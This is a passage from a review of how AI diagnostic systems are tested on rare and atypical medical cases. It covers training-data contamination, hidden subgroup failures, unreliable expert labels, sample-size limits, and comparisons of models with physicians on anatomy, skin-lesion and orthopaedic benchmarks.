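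Several of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser, although their automatic scoring left little room for favouritism. The models they tested date from between late 2023 and early 2025, and none could search, so a newer model with search might well beat Exomiser. DeepRare did beat it when both had genetic data, by 69.1% to 55.9% on 168 patients in Shanghai and by 63.6% to 58.0% on 162 patients in Hunan, where the difference amounts to nine patients. But DeepRare runs Exomiser as one of its tools, so the result shows that a language model can improve on Exomiser's output and is little evidence of how well DeepRare would do without it.

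Genetic data made a larger difference than the choice of system. DeepRare's score in Shanghai rose from 39.9% with symptoms alone to 69.1% with sequencing. Zhao and colleagues use a genetic test to confirm that a diagnosis is correct, and a doctor who has ordered that test already has much of the answer.

### Published cases and contamination

Supporters claim that a language model can learn a rare disease from case reports and then recognise it in a new patient. If the test patient is the one in the report, the model may instead be recalling the published answer, a problem researchers call contamination or data leakage. Search can make this worse, because a system might find the report while working on the case.

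Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results in their review at high risk of bias. For 18 of them, one reason was possible leakage, meaning that the model may have seen the test cases during training. The exception used case reports published after 2022, many of which were presumably too recent to be in the model's training data. The review's comparison of test collections suggests that leakage may be a serious problem.

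| Test collection | Share of diseases that are ultra-rare | Right disease ranked first, language models alone | Best result with search, tools or extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 64.5% | not reported |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 14.6% to 46.0% | 65.8% |
| Case reports from after 2022 | 30.1% | 16.2% to 19.7% | 34.1% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 15.4% to 23.6% | 41.4% |

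Accuracy tends to fall as the share of ultra-rare diseases rises, which counts against the claim that broad models have overcome the shortage of examples. A disease with three published patients is rare in the training text too. But the models generally did much worse on the recent case reports than on RareBench, even though the two have almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases. Contamination would produce such a gap, but there are other possible reasons for it. The recent reports cover a different disease in nearly every case, while RareBench has several patients per disease, and different studies used different models.

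The same doubt applies to the Microsoft result on difficult cases, because the New England Journal publishes each case with its answer and recent models may have been trained on both. The emergency cases come from hospital records instead of journal articles, so the system's large lead on those suggests that it was doing more than reproducing answers from its training data.

The diagnoses in the Shanghai comparison are less likely to have been in the training data, since the patients came from the hospital's own files. The 11 new diagnoses in the Boston study could not have been, because nobody had made them before and the laboratory confirmation came afterwards. This is less certain for the seven rediscoveries and for the Vanderbilt cases, which physicians had solved between 2016 and 2024 and some of which may have been published. Even so, the 11 patients are enough to show that a general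 model can find a rare disease that experts missed, though too few to show how often it would.

### Rare diseases with the usual signs

Broad training should help a model most when a patient has a very rare disease with its textbook signs, because the model only has to match the patient to a description that few doctors know. It may help less with a painless heart attack, since every doctor knows about heart attacks.

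Many of the rare-disease tests favour typical patients. Zhao and colleagues describe cases from research papers as often typical and relatively easy to diagnose. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 78% of the cases in one such collection, but in only 29% of 1,875 cases drawn from the records of a general hospital in Boston. Some of that drop may come from how researchers identified the rare-disease patients in those records. Reese and colleagues compare real published patients with 63 "textbook-like" descriptions from an earlier study, each with two to five characteristic signs. Language models had the right disease in their top ten for 81% to 89% of those descriptions, but the best model did so for 36.8% of the real patients, who had 16 recorded findings on average.

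DeepRare's mistakes suggest the same thing. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from its top five diagnoses. Factual errors explained only 2.5% of them. In 41%, the system reasoned sensibly but weighed the findings wrongly, for example by emphasising an antibody that occurs in many illnesses over a very low enzyme level that pointed to one. In another 38.5%, it chose a disease that closely resembles the right one. More reading may not fix either problem, since the system usually had the relevant facts but misjudged which mattered, much as doctors do when they give chest pain too much weight.

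There is some evidence that the Boston model can also diagnose atypical cases. It linked one patient's muscle disease to a gene, HSPB8, although the damage did not perfectly match the best-known disorder linked to that gene. The patient with a missing piece of chromosome 22 had come to attention because of psychosis. Both patients were atypical as well as rare, and specialists had missed them. But the study did not sort its patients by how typical they were, so nobody can calculate a success rate for the atypical ones. Tests designed around atypical presentations are better evidence on that point.

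The tests also give the models information that doctors often lack. Shyr and colleagues told the models that the patient had an undiagnosed rare disease. DeepRare, too, is mainly for patients already suspected of having one. Microsoft's emergency collection included only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, which probably removed some of the vaguest cases. An emergency doctor who sees a tired, sweating, elderly patient has no such hint, and the hard part may be suspecting anything unusual.

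Some hospitals are working on that earlier step. According to JMIR, a medical informatics journal, the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario uses an algorithm called ThinkRare to search its records for children who may have a rare disease but have never reached a genetics clinic. So far, it has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a 70% success rate. That would mean about three unsuccessful investigations for every seven diagnoses, a much better ratio than in the Boston study, though ThinkRare's patients had not already been through years of specialist review.

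## How failures on rare and atypical cases are measured

Most of the studies described so far give a model one score for all its patients. To measure how it does on atypical patients, researchers have to identify them in the test set, which is laborious. They also need the right answer for each one, which may be impossible to know if all the answers come from the experts whose blind spots are being examined.

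### Finding a subgroup that fails

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied hidden stratification, in which a good overall score conceals poor results on an unlabelled subgroup. They point out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different from one another, and that a model may fail on only one type.

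The most direct way to measure failures on rare cases is to decide in advance which subgroups matter and have an expert label them in the test set, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. They applied it to a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays and had a ranking score of 0.994, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by position and visibility. The model's sensitivity was 98.1% overall, but 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for the 81 that ran through the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of the misses. Most doctors can see a badly displaced fracture without help, so a model would be most useful for detecting the subtle ones.

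Schema completion can find only the subgroups its designers thought of. Labelling every combination of age, anatomy and disease type is impractical, and a list of subgroups goes out of date when a new treatment changes what patients look like on a scan.

In an error audit, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for something they have in common. A radiologist did this for a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The model's tasks included detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. The radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. Further labelling showed that the model scored 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without, compared with 0.87 overall. Its positive predictive value was 90% with a drain and 60% without. About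 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

The model had probably learned to look for the tube. But small untreated collapses are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too, so the tube may not explain the whole gap.

An auditor has to recognise a pattern in the errors, and can easily overlook one that involves only three or four patients. An audit also starts from recorded errors, so if the label is wrong in the same way as the model's output, the case counts as a success and the auditor never sees it.

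Clustering automates part of the search. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it gives an answer, and a clustering program groups images with similar numbers. If the model makes many more errors in one cluster than in another, a person looks at the images to find out why. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It did not work on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The model was much worse on some abnormalities than on others, but the clusters contained nearly the same mixture of them.

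Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so their program could not have isolated the 38 subtle hip fractures. It also worked within one label at a time, so it would have grouped a painless heart attack labelled as an infection with the infections, where nobody would be looking for missed heart attacks. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) built on this approach with a method for both measuring and improving results on the worst subgroup when nobody has labelled the subgroups.

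### Why a subgroup scores badly

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested some of the possible causes separately on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in which each broad category contains five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad categories only. Removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training data lowered its accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but its accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. When they instead mislabeled a quarter of the mountain pictures, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on their broad category fell by five points.

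A model can also fail on a common subgroup. In MURA, metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and the model scored 0.98 on them because metal is easy to see on an X-ray. Worn joints made up 43%, and it scored 0.76 on them. The signs of wear are subtle, and only 60% of the worn joints were labeled abnormal in the training data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave out findings that seldom matter to the patient. If so, this failure would be fairly harmless.

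More detailed labels may prevent some of these failures. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays. On 2,557 examinations, it scored 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the heart to one side. They treated a drop of more than 0.05 as clinically important and could rule one out in each of four subgroups: patients without a drain, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. The largest drop was among patients who were not upright, and posture was the only one of the four characteristics that the training labels had not covered.

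This is good evidence that a model need not depend on chest drains, but weaker evidence that the 124 labels are the reason, because Seah and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model with fewer labels. Their test X-rays came from the same sources as the training ones. The patients without drains included only 65 cases of simple pneumothorax and 39 of the tension type. The model did slightly better on those 39 than on tension cases overall, which Seah and colleagues attributed to the small numbers. Seah's contact address is at annalise.ai, the company behind the model, although Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author.

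Subgroups also overlap, so a low score may have more than one explanation. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, accounted for the links between race, age, breast density and what the image showed. Architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, still raised the risk that a model would miss an abnormality, while density and race had no significant effect. A matched test avoids much of this difficulty by changing only the atypical feature of a case.

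### How many cases are enough

Researchers often find too few atypical cases to support a firm conclusion. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably consistent with a test result. A common formula for it is (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *p* is the share of cases detected, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96.

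| Cases of the subtype | Interval if the model detects 80% of them | Interval if it detects all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 93% to 100% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 98% to 100% |

A model that finds eight of ten cases might be excellent or no better than a coin toss. Even a model that finds all ten could miss more than a quarter of such patients in future. The model found about 34 of the 38 subtle hip fractures, which gives a confidence interval of 76% to 96%. That is enough to show that it does worse on subtle hip fractures than on fractures in general, but it could be missing anywhere from one in 25 to one in four of the subtle ones.

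Large subgroups are expensive to collect. If a subtype accounts for one heart attack in 100, finding 200 cases takes about 20,000 heart attacks.

Comparing a model with a doctor is harder still. Suppose both read the same 50 atypical cases, and the model gets 40 right and the doctor 35. They might differ on only nine cases, with the model right on seven and the doctor on two. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. So a ten-percentage-point lead on 50 cases may be due to chance.

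Testing many subgroups creates the opposite risk. If a model does equally well everywhere, an auditor who tests 20 separate subgroups has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to differ at the usual 5% significance level. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked for such chance differences in the CIFAR-100 photographs by assigning pictures to subgroups at random. The variance in accuracy between subgroups fell by 66% on average, so most, but not all, of the original variation was real. An auditor who finds a suspicious subgroup should therefore test it again on new cases.

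### When the experts supply the answers

Even a large subgroup is of little use if its labels are wrong. Suppose a panel labels a share *c* of yes-or-no cases correctly, a model labels a share *a* correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the model's score against the panel is *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), which equals 1 − *c* + (2*c* − 1)*a*.

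For ordinary cases, on which the panel is right 90% of the time, a model with accuracy *a* scores 0.1 + 0.8*a*. The score rises with accuracy, but a perfect model gets only 90%. For deceptive cases, on which the panel is right 30% of the time, the score is 0.7 − 0.4*a*, so it falls as the model improves. On these cases, a model that is right about 90% of the time scores 34%, one that guesses scores 50%, and one that copies the panel exactly scores 100%.

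A very high agreement score can prove that a model shares some of the panel's errors. If the panel is wrong about 10% of cases and the model agrees with it on 95%, both must be wrong on at least 5% of all cases. Agreement of 95% is therefore useful evidence that the model resembles the experts, but it doesn't show that the model is right where they are wrong.

### Votes, discussion, biopsies and follow-up

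A reference standard can usually reveal errors that most of the panel shares only if it draws on something the panel didn't know. The usual standards differ considerably in how much they do this.

| Reference standard | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Cancels individual slips | Any error that most of the panel makes |
| Adjudication | Lets one expert persuade the others | An error that all of them make, or a correct dissenter who gives way |
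| Biopsy | Evidence from the tissue itself | Disease in patients whom nobody thought to biopsy, and pathologists' own errors |
| Long follow-up | What later happened to the patient | Disease that treatment hid, or patients who drop out of the records |

Discussion improved the labels in the retinopathy study by Krause and colleagues, but the specialists were still looking at the same photographs. Stutz and colleagues point out that adjudication cannot resolve a case if the image lacks the necessary information.

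Seah and colleagues used a reference standard that falls between expert opinion and patient outcome. Three chest radiologists labelled each X-ray separately, and could consult the patient's earlier and later images, the written reports and any CT report. Later images can help because a small lung collapse that is invisible on the first X-ray may be obvious on the next day's. The team still thought the radiologists might have missed some collapses, especially in patients who were lying down.

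A biopsy is more objective than expert consensus, but relying on it can bias a comparison between doctors and a model. Suppose that 100 patients have a cancer. In 80 of them it looks suspicious, and doctors take a biopsy that confirms it. In the other 20 it looks harmless, and doctors send them home without a biopsy. A model flags 76 of the 80 and five of the 20, so it finds 81 cancers and the doctors find 80. But if the test set contains only patients who had a biopsy, it leaves out the five cancers that only the model caught, and the doctors score 100% while the model scores 95%.

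Follow-up would reveal many of those 20 cancers, but only after months or years. By then it may be unclear whether a tumour was visible on the original scan. For a missed heart attack, the delay is usually only weeks. Researchers can combine the two standards by using biopsies where they exist and follow-up for everyone else.

A random sample of the cases on which the model and the experts agree needs rechecking, along with the cases on which they disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements saves money and can show whether the model or the experts were right, but it misses every error they share.

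### Errors in public X-ray labels

Many test sets have labels that are much less reliable than a majority vote of experts. Developers often train and test chest X-ray models on public collections whose labels were extracted by software from radiologists' written reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two radiologists check 120 images from each of two such collections. In MIMIC-CXR, one radiologist agreed with 52% of the labels and the other with 59%. In CheXpert, they agreed with 49% and 50%. For collapsed lungs, agreement was between 20% and 40%.

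The software caused most of these errors. When at least one radiologist rejected a label, the original report supported the radiologists in 61 of 71 cases from MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 from CheXpert. In one example, the software labelled a patient as having pneumonia because the report contained the word, even though the report ruled out the disease. Differences of opinion also contributed, since the two radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

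The sample contained 20 images for each of six labels, so the totals are not error rates for the whole collections, where some labels are far more common than others. With only 20 images per label, agreement on eight is compatible with a true rate from 22% to 61%. Still, labels this poor make subgroup results hard to interpret. Rafferty and Rajan found that a model trained on CheXpert scored 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.597 for those under 40. They think the model did worse on younger patients because the training data contained fewer of them. But the scores depend on the same automatic labels, and if those are less accurate for younger patients, part of the gap would come from the labels. The ChestX-ray14 labels used for the chest-drain result came from similar software.

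### Scoring a model against a range of opinions

When no biopsy or later event can settle a case, researchers can still account for disagreement among the experts who labeled it. Stutz and colleagues did this for models that identify skin conditions from photographs. They used dermatologists' ranked lists of possible diagnoses to simulate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, then scored the model against the most likely condition in each set.

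For one lesion, five of six dermatologists included melanoma in their lists of possible diagnoses, and four included haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One model's top three diagnoses included haemangioma but not melanoma, while another's included both. Both models would be correct if the test's only label were "haemangioma". Under one version of the new method, the first model scored 70% on this image and the second 100%. The new method is an improvement for patients with dangerous conditions that most experts consider possible but fewer consider most likely.

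At least a quarter of the cases in the data set used by Stutz and colleagues had no secure leading diagnosis. A model's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points across the simulations, which is more than the gap between many competing models. The results also depend on how reliable the dermatologists are assumed to be. Nobody knows the right value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of assumed values.

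Elangovan and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of reporting results separately for each level of agreement. They used 500 CheXpert test X-rays that five radiologists had graded directly, so the software errors described above do not apply. One task was to say whether the image showed a medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. When the five radiologists were unanimous, three other radiologists were right 98% of the time, and two general models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, were each right 72% of the time. When the five split three to two, the other radiologists scored 67% and the models 62% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to between five and seven.

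Dividing a test set in this way produces small groups. On the unanimous cases, Gemini 3 had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.35 for enlarged hearts, compared with 0.70 for the radiologists. But only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so changing two or three answers could have changed the result considerably.

Cases on which all the experts agree are the best for detecting a weak model, but they are poor for finding errors that the experts share, because a model that avoids such an error is marked wrong. Simulating a range of diagnoses has the same limit, because it includes only diagnoses that at least one expert proposed.

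### Disagreement about toxic comments

In content moderation, often no later fact can show who was right. Whether a comment is toxic depends partly on who reads it, so a test has to distinguish settled differences of opinion from careless mistakes. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to do this in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* and applied it to 1.8 million online comments collected by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Four to ten people had rated each comment.

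Gordon and colleagues wanted to score a classifier against each person's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same comment repeatedly. To estimate how often people depart from it, they used about 100,000 ratings in which someone had judged the same comment twice. If a person departs from the primary label with probability *q*, two of that person's answers to the same comment will differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). In one group of contested comments, repeated answers differed 29.1% of the time, so *q* is about 17.6%.

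If a share *p* of raters call a comment toxic and raters make random mistakes at rate *q*, the estimated share who hold that as their settled view is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − 2*q*). This correction raises a 60% vote to about 65%, because random mistakes push the vote toward an even split. The classifier still gives one answer per comment, but the test compares that answer with many people's settled views instead of one majority label.

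A popular toxicity classifier scored 0.973 against the majority labels but 0.726 against raters' settled views, and its sensitivity fell from 83% to 50%. A hypothetical classifier that predicted every majority label perfectly would have scored only 0.734 against the settled views, so the real one was already close to the limit for any system that predicts the majority view. The hypothetical classifier would have caught 49% of the settled "toxic" opinions and missed the rest because they concerned comments that most raters considered harmless.

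The drop was much smaller for tasks with clearer answers. A model that always predicted the majority label would match 91.1% of people's settled views about what a small photograph shows, and 99.7% of their settled views about which meaning a word has in a sentence.

These corrected figures are estimates. When Gordon and colleagues estimated *q* without using the repeated ratings, the limit for toxicity rose from 0.734 to 0.806. They also tested the method on comments that the same person had rated at least three times. The correction closed only about 27% to 36% of the gap between the scores and the right values. The method also does not correct for raters who are unlike the people affected by the decisions.

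In medicine, the same method would preserve the view of a radiologist who consistently sees a fracture where colleagues see none. It would show how much of this kind of disagreement a consensus score leaves out. A later scan could then show whether the radiologist was right, a check that is seldom possible when raters disagree about whether a comment is toxic.

### What a test report should state

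Published advice on testing medical AI covers part of what a reader needs. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subgroup separately and keep the information that identifies it, and notes that the American regulator, the FDA, requires subgroup results for approval. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, asks for each subgroup's sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that the model correctly clears), with confidence intervals. Elangovan and colleagues would add the number of experts per case and how far they agreed. To judge a model on atypical cases, a reader needs to know:

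- how the testers defined an atypical case, and whether they chose the subgroups before seeing the results;
- how many cases each subgroup contained, and the model's sensitivity and specificity there, with confidence intervals;
- where the correct answers came from, and what information they drew on that the model and the experts lacked;
- how many experts judged each case, and how the model did at each level of agreement;
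- how individual experts and groups of experts did on the same cases;
- which patients the testers left out, including those without a biopsy or follow-up and those whom experts called undiagnosable;
- what form the model's answer had to take, since this can change the score.

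## Whether models lose more accuracy than experts when a case is atypical

Atypical cases are harder for people as well as for models, so a drop in a model's accuracy on them proves little until someone has tested experts on the same cases. A full comparison needs the accuracy of both models and experts on both typical and atypical cases. If *M* is the model's accuracy and *E* the experts', the model loses more when *M*(typical) − *M*(atypical) is larger than *E*(typical) − *E*(atypical).

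A model can lose more accuracy than doctors do on atypical cases and still be more accurate than they are on those cases. Suppose a model detects 95% of heart attacks with chest pain and 70% of those without, while doctors detect 85% and 65%. The model loses 25 percentage points and the doctors lose 20, as critics of consensus training would predict. But the model still finds more of the heart attacks without chest pain, which is what a hospital would mainly care about.

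Most studies fill only one or two of the four cells.

### Six fingers, one kidney and three medical students

The anatomy test by Mayer and colleagues compares models and humans on both ordinary and unusual anatomy. They published a first version in late 2025, then added more models and the human comparison. The test has 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of ordinary anatomy, from seven kinds of imaging, including X-rays, ultrasound and plain photographs. The questions are simple and have definite answers, such as how many kidneys a scan shows or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. The tip is on the right in people with situs inversus, whose organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement.

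The average accuracy of ten leading models fell 39 percentage points, from 73% on ordinary anatomy to 34% on unusual anatomy. The accuracy of three medical students with little radiology experience fell about eight points, from 91.2% to 83.0%. Across all 25 models in the study, average accuracy fell from 71% to 28%.

The difference between students and models is smaller when measured by the relative increase in errors. The students' error rate roughly doubled, from 8.8% to 17.0%, while the ten models' grew by a factor of about 2.4, from 27% to 66%. The models declined more on either measure, but they also started with much lower accuracy.

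Mayer and colleagues also report a bias rate, the share of atypical images on which a model gives the answer that would be right for typical anatomy. For a hand with six fingers, that answer is five. The ten models had bias rates between 41% and 69%, compared with 11.7% for the students. GPT-5, the most accurate model on unusual anatomy, was right on 43% of those images, gave the typical answer on 49%, and made other mistakes on about 8%. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" in 95% of cases. The students gave the typical answer less often than the models did, but it still accounted for about two thirds of their errors.

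A program that ignored every image and always gave the usual answer would score about 100% on ordinary anatomy and 0% on unusual anatomy, or 50% overall. The ten models averaged 53.5% overall and the students 87%. Some of the models' 73% on ordinary anatomy therefore probably came from giving the usual answer without using the image, and so did part of their 39-point drop on unusual anatomy.

A small drop can also reflect low accuracy on ordinary cases rather than skill with unusual ones. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small general model, lost only seven points because it was right on just 44% of the ordinary images. Google's MedGemma 4B, which has the same design but extra medical training, scored 70% on ordinary anatomy, 26 points more than Gemma, but 33% on unusual anatomy, four points less. This is only one pair of models, but the pattern is what critics of training on typical cases would expect.

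Other remedies helped little. In the Qwen3-VL family, going from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on ordinary anatomy from 71% to 78% and on unusual anatomy from 25.0% to 25.9%. Warning the models that an image might show rare anatomy usually added 5 to 13 points, though one model got worse. Longer reasoning changed accuracy on unusual anatomy by at most four points. Mayer and colleagues think the relevant detail may be lost when the model first processes the image, in which case later reasoning could not recover it.

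Accuracy also depends on what the prompt leads a model to expect. When Mayer and colleagues gave models a false hint that the anatomy was unusual, the models failed on the ordinary images instead. A misleading line in a patient's notes might have a similar effect.

The test measures perception rather than diagnosis. Mayer and colleagues also tried a small set of questions about treatment, and three models did better on these with unusual anatomy than with ordinary anatomy. The models tended to pick the more cautious option, which was right for the unusual patients and wrong for the others. Their overall accuracy was close to that of a rule that ignored the image, so a study of only atypical patients would have overstated their skill.

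The human comparison group was also small, with three students and no radiologists. Radiologists would presumably have done better than the students on both sets, so their absence probably does not explain the models' larger loss. All the images came from public sources, and some may have been in the models' training data. That would tend to raise the models' scores, so it cannot explain their poor results on unusual anatomy.

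### Rare tumours in a test for dermatologists

*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study than the anatomy test and, unlike it, includes experts. It compared three AI systems with 652 physicians, whose experience ranged from less than one year to more than ten. Each physician was tested on 100 skin lesions from a set of 1,117.

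In HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Luc Thomas, one of the researchers, explains that he thought earlier contests between doctors and AI were unfair to the doctors because they did not resemble a real consultation. The new test went beyond melanomas and moles to include other cancers, harmless growths and some very rare tumours, such as Merkel cell tumours. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* adds that the researchers deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of everyday practice.

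The table shows how often the systems and two groups of physicians chose the right one of nine diagnostic categories.

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than ten years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, using close-up skin images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with less than three years' experience | 68.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient details added | 66.3% |
| An older neural network | 56.7% |

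PanDerm is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Thomas says it learned from two million unselected images without supervision, so its basic training did not depend on a panel's diagnoses. It did much better than the older network and matched physicians with three to ten years' experience. Adding the photographs and patient details lowered its accuracy by about six points, although a dermatologist would normally want both.

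The systems ranked in nearly the same order when the task was only to tell benign lesions from malignant ones, but the comparison with physicians had a different result. The ASCO Post reports that the image-only PanDerm model had a ranking score of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' consensus. The model correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions as benign. Its balanced accuracy, the average of that figure and its sensitivity, was 0.82, which implies that it detected only about 70% of the malignant ones. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity. The model's advantage therefore came largely from avoiding false alarms, which is less help to a patient with an unusual cancer.

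The published summary does not give separate results for typical and atypical lesions, so it can't show how much accuracy PanDerm and the physicians each lost on atypical ones. The two-point gap between PanDerm and the most experienced physicians could be the same across all lesions, or, if a sixth of the lesions were atypical, it could come from a 12-point gap on those and none on the rest. The study does show that a modern system can come close to experts on a collection that includes rare tumours, and that experience still matters there.

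### When experts fail on the same images

The skin-image study by Cino and colleagues reports separate results for easy and hard cases, but the researchers chose the cases based on the models' performance. The models therefore scored 100% on the easy cases and 0% on the hard ones by design, so the study can measure only the dermatologists' loss of accuracy. The accuracy of the dermatologists' majority diagnosis fell by about 37 points, from 66.2% to 29.6%.

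Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement in that study, is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of answers that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each side uses each diagnosis. The dermatologists reached a majority on 152 of the hard images. The majority chose melanoma for 64 of the 152, and 58 of the 152 were melanomas. If they had assigned the same diagnoses at random, they would have correctly chosen melanoma in about 16% of images (64/152 × 58/152). Chance matches on the other diagnoses raise *p*ₑ to 23%. Kappa is then (0.296 − 0.231) / (1 − 0.231), or 0.08. For the easy images, *p*ₑ is 13% and kappa is 0.61.

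On the hard images, the dermatologists did little better than if their own answers had been shuffled among the images. They had learned differently from the models and failed too, so the way developers train models is unlikely to be the only reason the models failed. Wrong labels are also an unlikely explanation, given the biopsies. But if an image lacks the information that the biopsy supplied, neither a doctor nor a model could reliably make the diagnosis from it.

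Agreement among the dermatologists, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, fell from 0.456 on the easy images to 0.275 on the hard ones, which also suggests that many of the hard images were ambiguous. Ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation, since the majority chose wrong diagnoses every time on some lesions, such as the basal cell carcinomas.

Poor images account for some of the failures. Cino and colleagues call image quality a primary driver in their summary, but the dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose. Even if all 18 were among the 190 hard images, the other 172 would not have been flagged. Cino and colleagues conclude that the reason for the shared errors is still an open question.

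The models were wrong on the same images more often than chance can explain. Across the whole collection, every model was wrong on 823 images. When the researchers shuffled each model's errors at random among the images 100,000 times, each shuffle usually produced between zero and three images that all the models missed.

The classifiers in this study were older designs than PanDerm, and a newer model might recognise some of the 823. But the result is a reason to be cautious about tests that consist only of a model's failures. If the images are ambiguous, experts may lose as much accuracy as the model, or nearly as much, and the model's low score is little guide to how it would perform on atypical patients whose scans contain a clear answer.

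### ClinEdge and cases chosen to mislead

Systems more recent than those in the anatomy test also do badly when experts choose cases to mislead them. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 cases from real patients, mostly involving bones and joints. Each case had a feature that experienced clinicians expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that a hurried reader would miss. The correct answers came from what had happened to the patients, including what surgeons found when they operated.

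The systems passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21.0%. The best systems passed eight of the 32 cases and the worst passed five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every system failed the same 11 cases, about a third of the total.

In one of those 11, a 73-year-old woman had a painful, swollen knee after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most of the systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, although they all had the same X-ray. Two recommended replacing the implant, which the grading notes describe as completely unnecessary. In another case, an X-ray showed two fractures, and only two systems identified both. The usual error was to stop looking after finding one abnormality.

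Sharma and colleagues say that these figures aren't an error rate for ordinary practice. If one patient in 50 resembled a ClinEdge case, and a system failed on 79% of those patients and 5% of everybody else, its overall error rate would be about 6.5%. Nobody has measured how common such patients are. The 79% also may not apply to unusual patients in general, because the clinicians chose these cases expecting them to be difficult.

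Other features of the test made it harder. A multiple-choice answer passed only if both the choice and the reasoning were sound. Several of the wrong options were answers the systems had given to an open-ended version of the same question. Most of the systems chose the same wrong option in nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, and the reuse of their earlier answers probably explains some of that agreement. Six patients appeared twice, once in each format, so the 32 cases describe only 26 situations. In 16 of the 42 comparisons between the two formats, the same system passed one version and failed the other.

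Still, a vote among several AI systems would keep many of their mistakes, because their failures overlap. Pairs of systems reached the same result, pass or fail, in 74.4% of cases on average, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were unrelated.

ClinEdge tests models on atypical cases, but it has no typical cases and no physicians working under the same conditions for comparison. Sharma and colleagues write that a surgical trainee should be able to handle this material, but they haven't tested this. They plan to add physicians in the next version. They may also sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept private, so they have some interest in the test being seen as difficult.

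### Common diseases, rare diseases and early guesses

An earlier study, *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024), tested ChatGPT, using GPT-4, on 25 written cases of common diseases with unusual signs. Two physicians sorted the cases into four levels, from nearly typical to markedly atypical. ChatGPT included the correct diagnosis in its first five suggestions in 67% of the nearly typical cases, and this fell to 44%, 25% and 17% at the increasingly atypical levels. ChatGPT ranked a heart attack in a 55-year-old woman second, but missed a case of appendicitis and a tear in the aorta.

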